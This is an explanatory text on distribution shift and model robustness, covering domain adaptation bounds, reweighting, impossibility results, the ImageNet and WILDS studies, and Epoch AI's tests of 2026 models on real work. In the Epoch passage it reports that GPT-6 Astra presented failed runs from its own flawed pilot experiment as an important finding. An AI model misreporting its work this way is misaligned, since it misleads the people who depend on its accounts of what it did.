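A hospital that is about to adopt a model often has plenty of its own records but no reliable outcomes for them. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that makes use of such records. It applies to a model h from a given class of models, such as all linear rules:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

When developers estimate d from samples, they must add a further term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases grows.

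The quantity ½d is the largest change between the two distributions in how often any two models in the class disagree. It depends only on the inputs. Developers approximate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier performs poorly, that suggests the distance is small.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the class can achieve. A small λ means that one model could do well in both settings. Calculating λ requires outcomes from both settings.

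To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree in use. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the development data. In the development data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

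When the class contains only "follow A" and "follow B", ½d is 0.36, because the two models disagree on 14% of cases in development and on 50% in use. λ is 0.20, because "follow A" has an error of 10% in each setting. The bound on the error of "follow B" in use is therefore 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61, and its actual error is 0.50.

The jump in disagreement from 14% to 50% is a useful warning, and the hospital could notice it without any outcome data. But it would not show which feature had failed. If A had become worthless while B was still right for 95% of patients, the two would also disagree on 50% of cases, and the unlabelled records would have exactly the same distribution. "Follow B" would then be the right choice. Only outcomes from the new hospital can distinguish the two situations. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) states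 more generally that λ usually cannot be estimated without labels from the new setting.

### Reweighting the test cases

If the hospital knows how its inputs differ and has good reason to think that the relation of outcome to input is the same, it can estimate the new error directly. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities, or densities, of input x in development and in use. Averaging the loss over Q is the same as averaging it over P after multiplying each case by the ratio of the two:

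R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Hu and colleagues use this identity with a ratio that covers inputs and outcomes jointly. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) cancels, so the ratio depends only on the inputs. The identity also needs p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is, because cases that never occurred cannot be reweighted.

Suppose that older patients make up 10% of the test set but will make up 60% of the patients in deployment, and that within each age group, the patients in deployment resemble those in the test set.

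| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test cases | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the cases in use | 40% | 60% |
| Error of the model | 5% | 15% |
| Weight | 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 |

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% on one group of cases and 15% on another. If the first group makes up 90% of the test set and the second 10%, the test error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If the error rate within each group stays the same in use, an auditor can calculate the expected error from the new shares without collecting new outcomes. With shares of 40% and 60%, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%.

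The correction makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now depends on a small part of the test set. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 10,000 test cases, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 37,800, so n_eff is about 2,650. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to weighted sums. For fixed numbers of younger and older test patients, it gives the earlier formula with n_eff in place of n, so the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

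The margin widens quickly as the groups become more unequal. If only 1% of the 10,000 test patients were older, n_eff would be about 280 and the margin about 8 points. If the test set had no older patients, reweighting would be impossible.

The 11% also depends on older patients being alike in both settings. If the new hospital's older patients come mostly from nursing homes and have several other illnesses, the 15% error measured on older patients in the original setting may not apply to them. Weights that account for those illnesses would help, but each added input makes the ratio harder to estimate and leaves fewer comparable cases. Reweighting can also help monitor models whose outcomes arrive late.

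### What no algorithm can guarantee

Zhao gives a simple proof that no algorithm can avoid these assumptions if the new setting contains kinds of cases that the development data lack. Suppose that all the development patients were adults, but 20% of the patients the model is used on are children. Imagine two possible worlds that are identical except that every child has the opposite outcome. The development data are the same in both, so an algorithm has no basis for producing a different model in each. Every prediction for a child is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world the model errs on at least half the children, or at least 10% of all patients.

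Assuming covariate shift, which requires the relation of outcome to input to stay the same, does little to rule this out. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the development inputs are all odd multiples of a small number and have outcome 0, while the inputs in use are all even multiples and have outcome 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both settings, so none has two different outcomes. The two sets of inputs are also spread over the same range, so simple cut-off rules can barely tell them apart. Yet a model that has learned to answer 0 is wrong on nearly every case in use.

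The example is artificial, but detailed patient records have the same property. Hardly any two are identical, so almost any pattern of outcomes in the new setting is compatible with covariate shift.

The theorems cover all algorithms that use labelled development cases and unlabelled cases from the new setting. Covariate shift is not enough for success when combined with only a small distance between the two settings' inputs or only a small λ. With either pair of assumptions, for any algorithm, there are outcomes that satisfy the assumptions and give the model an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. Earlier work had shown that a small distance and a small λ are enough together. So one cannot drop the requirement of a small λ without replacing it with another assumption, even though checking it requires new outcomes.

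More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, show that no algorithm does better than guessing on new inputs if every combination of outcomes for those inputs is equally plausible. Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no outcome for three patients whose records are unlike any in the development data. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes, and whatever the model predicts, it averages 1.5 correct answers out of three across them.

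But if every combination were equally plausible, similar patients would be no more likely to have similar outcomes than dissimilar patients, and medicine would be impossible too. The theorems show that successful prediction always depends on some regularity in the world. They don't show whether a particular hospital has it.

### A missing guarantee does not predict a drop

These theorems describe what could happen, but they are easy to misread as predictions. For example, the total variation bound allows the error of "follow A" to reach 55%, but it stays at 10% because A is the feature that works everywhere. A change in the population can even reduce the error. If the hospital in the age example had developed its model on a population with 60% older patients and then used it on one with 10%, the error would have fallen from 11% to 6%.

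Ben-David, Luu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of examples. Suppose the development inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1, except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. The model must be a cut-off that predicts 1 below some value and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.97, which is wrong only on the top 1% of inputs, so its test accuracy is 99%. In use, all the inputs lie above 0.99, so the model is wrong on every one.

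| Outcomes above 0.99 in use | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining on reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1, as in development | 0% | 100% |
| All 0 | 100% | 0% |

Both rows have the same labelled development data, unlabelled new data, test score and size of change in the inputs, and neither has any guarantee. Yet the original model fails completely in the first row and becomes perfect in the second. Reweighting corrects the model in the first row but makes it fail in the second, where covariate shift does not hold.

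An auditor who finds that P and Q differ therefore knows that the test score alone can't establish how well the model will perform in the new setting, but does not yet know whether performance will fall. Finding out how often it falls, and by how much, requires outcomes from new settings.

### Algorithms that can refuse a new setting

Some recent theory does not require an algorithm to succeed in every setting. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled development cases and unlabelled cases from the new setting. It either accepts the new setting and supplies a model with a guaranteed bound on its error, or rejects the setting. It must accept, with high probability, if the distribution of inputs has not changed, since otherwise it could meet the guarantee by rejecting every setting.

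A finer version, called PQ learning, lets the algorithm refuse individual cases. It may refuse only a small fraction of cases from the development distribution, and in use it must rarely accept a case and get it wrong. A hospital would usually find this more useful, because doctors could handle the refused cases and leave the rest to the model.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the development distribution, learning with the option to reject a whole setting is as hard as learning with the option to refuse individual cases. An algorithm that rejects a whole setting has, in effect, found a difference between old and new inputs. The paper's method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions and refuses cases in regions that contain almost only new inputs.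 Where the algorithm accepts, the method uses the model that the algorithm supplies for that region. Regions that contain almost only old inputs hardly matter, because few cases in use fall there.

The equivalence also means that finding a fast algorithm of either kind for linear rules, without assumptions about the development inputs, is at least as hard as solving a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Fast algorithms exist for development inputs with a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues also give a fast method for linear rules that needs no such distribution, but the algorithm must be able to choose development inputs and obtain their outcomes before it receives the new cases. A hospital can seldom provide such outcomes, since it would have to find or create patients with particular records.

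In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter condition for accepting a model. For every candidate rule in a given class, the model must disagree with the rule on the new inputs no more often than the rule was wrong on the development data, plus a small margin ε. This can be checked without new outcomes, and it implies that the model's error in use is at most λ + ε, where λ is the lowest sum of development error and error in use that any candidate rule achieves. In use, the model is wrong only where the rule that achieves λ is wrong or where the two disagree, and the condition limits their disagreement to that rule's development error plus ε. The older guarantee was λ + ε plus the development error of the best rule. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases and nothing has changed, the older guarantee allows an error of about 15% and the new one about 10%.

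In the two-feature example, a model can pass only if it disagrees with "follow A" on at most about 10% of the new cases and with "follow B" on at most about 5%. This is possible only if A and B disagree with each other on at most about 15% of those cases. They disagree on 50%, so no model can pass and the algorithm rejects the new hospital. On the development distribution they disagree on only 14%, so a model can meet both conditions by following A in some of those disagreements and B in the rest.

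These methods do not rule out a concept shift. Klivans and colleagues assume that the same rule determines the outcomes in both settings. Stavropoulos does not assume this, but the resulting guarantee includes the unknown λ. If every label flips, as in the example of cats and dogs, the algorithm still accepts, λ is 1, and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong every time. An acceptance is therefore evidence only that the change in inputs is harmless for the given class of rules.

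### The argument that deployment always differs

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith mainly argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but part of their case concerns supervised learning in general. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that behave non-ergodically, which means that averages over one long history need not match averages over all possible histories. They conclude that the deployment distribution will always differ from the training distribution. Since the usual guarantee requires the two to be the same, they say that even an excellent test result "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

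This is correct as a statement about Hoeffding's bound, because step 4 fails as written if P and Q differ at all. But some assurance is still possible. If the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.01, the error can change by at most one percentage point, which few hospitals would mind. Landgrebe and Smith's formula for the difference between the distributions can be read to mean that some cases in use could not have come from the training distribution at all. Even then, the increase in error depends on how many such cases there are. If they make up 2% of the cases and the rest are distributed as before, the error rises by at most two percentage points.

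The inference from non-ergodic behaviour to a changing distribution is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5% a round. Wealth is non-ergodic, but the multiplier has the same distribution in every round. A model that predicts the next multiplier would therefore face no distribution shift, and a held-out test of it would be valid. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, and hospitals are certainly less regular than coin tosses. But showing a large shift requires evidence about hospitals, because non-ergodicity alone does not establish one.

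They write that the failure of a coding benchmark, in which an audit found many faulty problems, "does not show that capability is absent". Similarly, the loss of the usual guarantee when a model is used in a new hospital does not mean that the model will do badly there.

No amount of development data can show which changes are coming, so an auditor can offer only conditional assurance. For example, an auditor might say that the error will stay below 12% as long as older patients make up no more than 60% of the total and patients of each age remain like those in the development data. The hospital can track the share of older patients from its records. Checking the second condition is harder and requires knowledge of the hospital, new outcome data, or both.

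## How much performance has dropped in new settings

The mildest new setting is a second test set made in nearly the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made such test sets for two well-known image collections, and every model they tried was less accurate on the new images.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for candidates. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the images that really belonged to each class. After almost ten years of intense research on these images, Recht and colleagues repeated the process in three steps:

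1. They collected new candidates from Flickr, using photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals.
2. They showed workers grids of 48 images with instructions based on the original ones, and mixed in some of the old test images. At least ten workers saw each image. The share of them who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object.
3. For each class, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the old images. They checked the result by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

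This gave 10,000 new images. They made another 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on the old test set | Accuracy on the new test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: best model on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152, a widely used design | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
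| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: a method older than modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

The drop could have three causes. One is chance, but with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point. Another is overfitting to the old test set through years of repeated use. The third is that the new images come from a slightly different distribution.

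To separate the last two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had improved accuracy only on the particular images in the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most. But the more accurate models, which were mostly newer, tended to lose less. On ImageNet, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it came with about 1.7. This agrees with the evidence from Kaggle competitions, although it can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

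The remaining explanation is a difference in distribution. Recht and colleagues showed how sensitive the scores are to the distribution by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidate images. All three sets had correct labels, and workers had selected the images in each set more than 70% of the time on average.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
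|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. The new images seem to be harder only for machines. In a preliminary test on the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models, people did about equally well on the old and new ones.

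### Why the new images were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images in the first row of that table did not match the old ones in clarity, although they were supposed to. The result in that row would be puzzling if they had matched.

Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. If 60% of all workers would select an image, nine or ten workers in a group of ten will still select it about 5% of the time, and the image will be wrongly counted as very clear. The opposite error also occurs, but the raw Flickr pool probably contains far more unclear images than the old test set, which its makers had already filtered. A high measured frequency is therefore more often due to luck for Flickr images than for images from the old test set.

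Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model. If n workers judge each image, a fraction

n / (n + α + β)

of the finished test set has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest has the distribution of the raw candidates. The numbers α and β describe how the frequencies vary among the candidates. With α = β = 2, ten workers per image make the fraction 71%, and forty workers make it 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias entirely.

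Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The frequencies averaged 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

So models probably lose only a few points on new images that are truly as clear as the old ones. But the result is hardly reassuring about deployment, because a careful team followed a documented recipe and checked that its images matched the originals, and a remaining difference still lowered scores by about eight points. A hospital that adopts somebody else's model has much less control over how closely its patients resemble the developer's.

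### Drops in practical applications

Most new settings differ from the old one by more than this. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten data sets whose test cases come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, periods or groups of people than most or all of the training cases. They trained a standard model on each data set in the ordinary way. Researchers usually cite this study for the claim that good held-out scores do not carry over to new settings. The table gives eight of the ten results.

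| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison score | Score after the change | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | Old setting |
| Identifying animals in photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Old setting |
| Completing computer code | Software project | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% | Old setting |
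| Recognising genetic treatments of cells | Batch of experiments | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | Trained partly on new setting |
| Finding wheat heads in field images | Country | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Trained partly on new setting |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Years and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Trained partly on new setting |
| Estimating wealth from satellites | Country | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 | Trained partly on new setting |
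| Detecting toxic comments | Group that the comment mentions | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | Average against worst group |

Macro F1 scores each species on the share of its photographs that the model finds and the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. It then averages the scores over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. For wealth, the measure is the lower of the correlations in urban and rural areas.

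Performance often drops for mundane reasons. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. A camera trap stays in one place, so a new trap has a different background, angle and lighting, and different animals walk past it. Programmers on different projects use different libraries.

In the toxic comments row, 56.0% is the model's accuracy on the combination of group and correct answer where it did worst, not its accuracy on a new website. The training data includes comments about every group. A model can reach 92.2% on average while doing little better than chance on, for example, harmless comments that mention a particular group. Its overall accuracy would be much lower on a site where such comments were common.

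### Telling a shift from a harder task

The last column of the table matters because a drop can have two causes. The model may generalize poorly to the new setting, or the task may be harder there. In some regions, for instance, wheat grows so densely that any model would have trouble counting the heads.

Take the pneumonia model, which had an AUROC of 0.88 at the first hospital and 0.79 at the second. Suppose that the developers replace part of the training data with records from the second hospital, and the new model reaches 0.82 on other patients there. The figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

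| Model | Tested at the first hospital | Tested at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the first hospital only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Trained on a mixture from both | | 0.82 |

Performance drops by 0.09, from 0.88 at the first hospital to 0.79 at the second. The shift accounts for 0.03 of this, since a model trained on local records would have avoided that part. The other 0.06 remains even with local records, perhaps because the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose or its records are worse. Attributing the whole difference between the two scores to the shift would therefore overstate its effect.

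Koh and colleagues therefore recommend testing both models on the same new cases. Ideally, the comparison model would train only on data from the new setting, but that requires as many labelled cases from that setting as the original model had. They instead trained it on a mix of data from both settings, keeping the training set about the same size. This may understate how well a model trained only on new-setting data could perform, because the mixed model has to fit both settings.

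The four rows with this comparison are the best evidence in the table that the shifts themselves lower performance. In the wheat data, a model trained partly on the new countries scored 13.7 points higher on the same kind of images than one trained only on other countries. Koh and colleagues add that their gaps are slightly too small, because they tuned all the models' settings for performance after the shift.

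The first three rows compare new cases with old ones, so a drop could partly reflect harder cases. This is probably not a problem for cameras and code. The data come from 323 cameras and 8,421 software projects, divided at random, so the new ones should be about as difficult as the old ones on average. The tumour data come from only five hospitals, and the final test uses just one. The tumour result also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital. Its 22.9-point drop is the most striking medical result here, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of a new setting than the wheat result.

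The distinction matters less for a decision about deployment, because patients at the second hospital get a model with an AUROC of 0.79 whatever the reason. Under the definition of robustness, the whole 0.09 drop counts against the model. The distinction is useful for deciding what to do next. In the example, local training data could recover 0.03, while the rest would require better inputs or a different use.

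### Shifts that did little harm

The WILDS results are not evidence of how large a drop to expect in general, because Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large drops. They wanted a benchmark for improving models, and a data set without a drop would have been useless for that. They also describe several candidates they examined and left out.

New drivers, weather, times and locations caused no substantial drop for a model that had to report what kinds of objects appeared in driving videos. Other researchers had found that models for locating or outlining objects performed worse under such changes on the same data, so the effect of a change also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues suspect that harder tasks have larger drops. For reviews on Amazon and Yelp, many changes of product category, user or period caused only modest drops. Koh and colleagues did include the Amazon data in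 their benchmark in another form, which scores the model on the users for whom it is least accurate. Its accuracy was 71.9% on average but only 53.8% for the user at the tenth percentile.

Another candidate concerned the New York police department's "stop-and-frisk" policy. The model had to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. Its performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but distribution shift probably does not explain the differences. They did not shrink when Koh and colleagues trained separate models on the groups and places with the worst results, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the model did worst, already made up more than 90% of the stops. More likely, the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

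Changes in setting can also have a combined effect. In the satellite data, the model's accuracy differed between regions only on images from later years than the training data. Comparing regions on older images, and measuring only the worldwide average on later ones, would have missed this difference.

### Rankings often carry over when scores do not

A developer choosing among models may care less about the size of the drop than about whether the best model on the old test is still the best in the new setting. On the new ImageNet images, the order of the models barely changed overall, though the top model fell to third place.

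In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy in the new setting against its accuracy in the old one. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for the satellite data. More training data, longer training or different hyperparameters changed a model's accuracy in both settings but seldom moved it off the line.

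The line is straightest if one first converts each accuracy to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 98% is about 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the conversion, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where u and v are the same for every model. If u is 1 and v is −0.5, then models with old accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% fall to about 31%, 69% and 94%. The order stays the same, and the best model loses the fewest points.

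Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulty follows a bell curve in both test sets, u and v depend only on the average and spread of difficulty in each set. They present the model as an illustration, and nobody has shown that real images fit it.

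The regularity is much stronger than theory would lead one to expect. The total variation bound limits how far a model's accuracy can move, but within that limit each model could move differently. Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears under stricter conditions. Their proof concerns linear classifiers and two classes of cases that form round, bell-shaped clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds partly in a random direction and changes their spread. If the models were built without any information about that direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ a given model satisfies

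| Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

Here α is the factor by which the original separation of the clouds shrinks or grows, β is the size of the random movement, σ is the original spread, and γ is the factor by which the spread changes. The right-hand side becomes small when the number of dimensions, d, is large, because a random direction is then nearly at right angles to the direction a given model relies on. The random part of the shift therefore hardly affects any model, and the rest of the shift affects them all by the same rule.

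The result can fail in practice when the direction of the shift is not random with respect to the model. In the two-feature example, training favours the X-ray order, and that is the feature that changes at the new hospital.

### Where the old ranking misleads

The tumour data are the clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found. Models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the old hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one.

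Some models reach about 95% at the new hospital, so its images cannot be inherently much harder. Most of the drop from 93.2% to 70.3% therefore probably comes from the shift, although the original comparison could not show this. A developer could choose a model that is useless at the new hospital over an excellent one, because the old scores do not distinguish them.

Another exception shows that regular and irregular shifts can differ only slightly. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images independently, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images. Both changes would probably look like ordinary image degradation to a person. This fits their theory, in which the linear relationship can fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

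Accuracy in the old and new settings can even be negatively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the outcome, can be enough to cause this. For example, a model might fit wrongly labelled training cases by relying on their irrelevant details, which may do little damage on familiar data but a great deal when those details change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers in the new setting, and find that shortcuts can have a similar effect by keeping the model from learning the more complex features that matter.

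The two-feature example gives a reversed line with simple numbers. Suppose a model predicts from the X-ray order (feature B) for a randomly chosen share of patients and from temperature and oxygen (feature A) for the rest.

| Share of patients for whom the model follows B | Accuracy in the development data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% |

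Each one-point gain on the held-out test lowers performance in use by eight points, so a developer who keeps improving the test score will keep making the deployed model worse.

An auditor can therefore treat a better held-out score as some evidence for a better model, particularly if held-out scores and scores in the new setting were linearly related across many models under a similar shift. The evidence is weak where a model could plausibly have learned a shortcut. Models with equally good held-out scores can also perform similarly in a new setting. In most of the WILDS data sets, results from repeated training runs varied only slightly more in the new setting than in the old one. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because their training data came from many sources and they used validation data from another source to choose among models.

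### Training methods meant to close the gap

Koh and colleagues also tested three methods that use the source of each training case, such as the hospital or camera it came from:

- CORAL penalises a network if its internal representation of the cases has different averages and correlations in different sources.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation for which the same final prediction rule is best in every source.
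- Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever source or group currently has the highest loss. In the two-feature example, comparing models by their worst hospital picked the right one, and this method builds the same idea into training.

The table gives their scores after the change of setting, with the same measures as before.

| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
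| Tumours | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Treated cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

In the benchmark's 25 comparisons with ordinary training, excluding those on toxic comments, a special method had the higher average only once, when CORAL gained 1.8 points on the animal photographs. In several of the other comparisons, the special method scored lower than ordinary training by much more than that.

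The toxic comments are different because the groups that matter occur in the training data and have labels there. Protecting these known groups seems much easier than preparing for an unknown hospital. Group DRO, which can give more weight to a group that the model handles badly, raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 points. CORAL and IRM also improved it, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementations, which showed the model more examples from the smaller groups. Even the best result was 22 points below the ordinary model's average accuracy.

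Training against deliberate attacks did not help with the mild shift in CIFAR-10 either. Recht and colleagues tested one model trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image, and its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what the line for ordinary models predicted.

How developers choose among finished models may matter more, but the evidence conflicts. In WILDS, choosing with validation data from another new setting worked at least as well as choosing with data from familiar settings. Koh and colleagues cite a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that found the opposite on a different benchmark, but they point out that this benchmark's data come from fewer sources, which can differ as much as cartoons and photographs do. Performance on one unfamiliar source may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the next.

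### What pretraining changes

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. It can also make a model more robust, since the general dataset may contain variation that the task's own data lack. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining improved accuracy in both the old and the new setting on the three tasks they compared most closely. Whether it also reduced the drop in accuracy between settings depended on the task.

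For the CIFAR-10 images and the satellite data, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as the other models. They were more accurate, but their accuracy dropped as much as that of any model with the same original test accuracy would have. For the animal photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps when a new camera has an unusual angle because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. This variety would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

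ImageNet models can also be tested on CIFAR-10 without further training, because ImageNet includes the same kinds of objects. Their training gave them no advantage on the old CIFAR-10 images over a newer set, and their scores on the two were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. Some difference remained, so part of the usual drop comes from training on the old collection and part from the new images being harder for current methods. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions, scored slightly above the usual line relating old and new scores when tested without further training.

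Fine-tuning a pretrained model may remove some of this advantage. Miller and colleagues describe concurrent work that measured "effective robustness", or how far a model sits above the line for models without pretraining. As fine-tuning continued, the models became more accurate but lost effective robustness. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own records could therefore improve the model's score on local patients while making it more dependent on local practices.

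These experiments date from 2021, and their pretrained models were tiny by 2026 standards. They show that broad training data can reduce a drop in performance, but they are a poor guide to how large the drop would be for a current model on the same tests.

### General-purpose models on real work

For the general-purpose models of 2026, it is hard even to compare performance in old and new settings. Their training data cover so much that there is no single held-out test, so users rely on collections of benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these benchmarks into one index. It has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees.

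*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that work by each of the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading list. The two models were also close on the index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Their successors are again roughly tied on the index, but no longer on Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

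A score of 65% also overstates how useful the work is. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on text length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. Benchmarks tend to contain clearly defined tasks because they are easier to grade.

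The index and the grading list use different scales, so one score cannot be subtracted from the other, and the 17-point gap is not a measured drop like those in the earlier examples. An average can also hide existing differences between models. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on mathematics and on the index as a whole but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Two models with equal averages may therefore perform differently on a particular employer's work, even without any distribution shift in the strict sense.

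Epoch's test also has a selection effect similar to the one in WILDS. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep falling short on a test that drops the tasks they have mastered, even as they take over more of the work.

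## Stating the claim that an audit will test

At the second hospital, the pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.79. Whether that is a failure depends on what the developers claimed beforehand. No result can contradict the claim that "the model is robust". To make it testable, an auditor has to specify the measure, the reference value, the conditions, the tolerance, the subgroups and the consequences of failure, preferably before anyone sees results from the new setting.

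### The measure and the cut-off

Suppose nurses use the score to rank waiting patients and to send anyone above a cut-off straight to a doctor. AUROC measures how good the ranking is. To assess the cut-off, the hospital needs the sensitivity, which is the share of patients with pneumonia who score above it.

The right cut-off depends on how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Flagging a patient whose probability of pneumonia is p is worthwhile if p times the harm of a missed case exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a missed case is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/40, or 2.5%.

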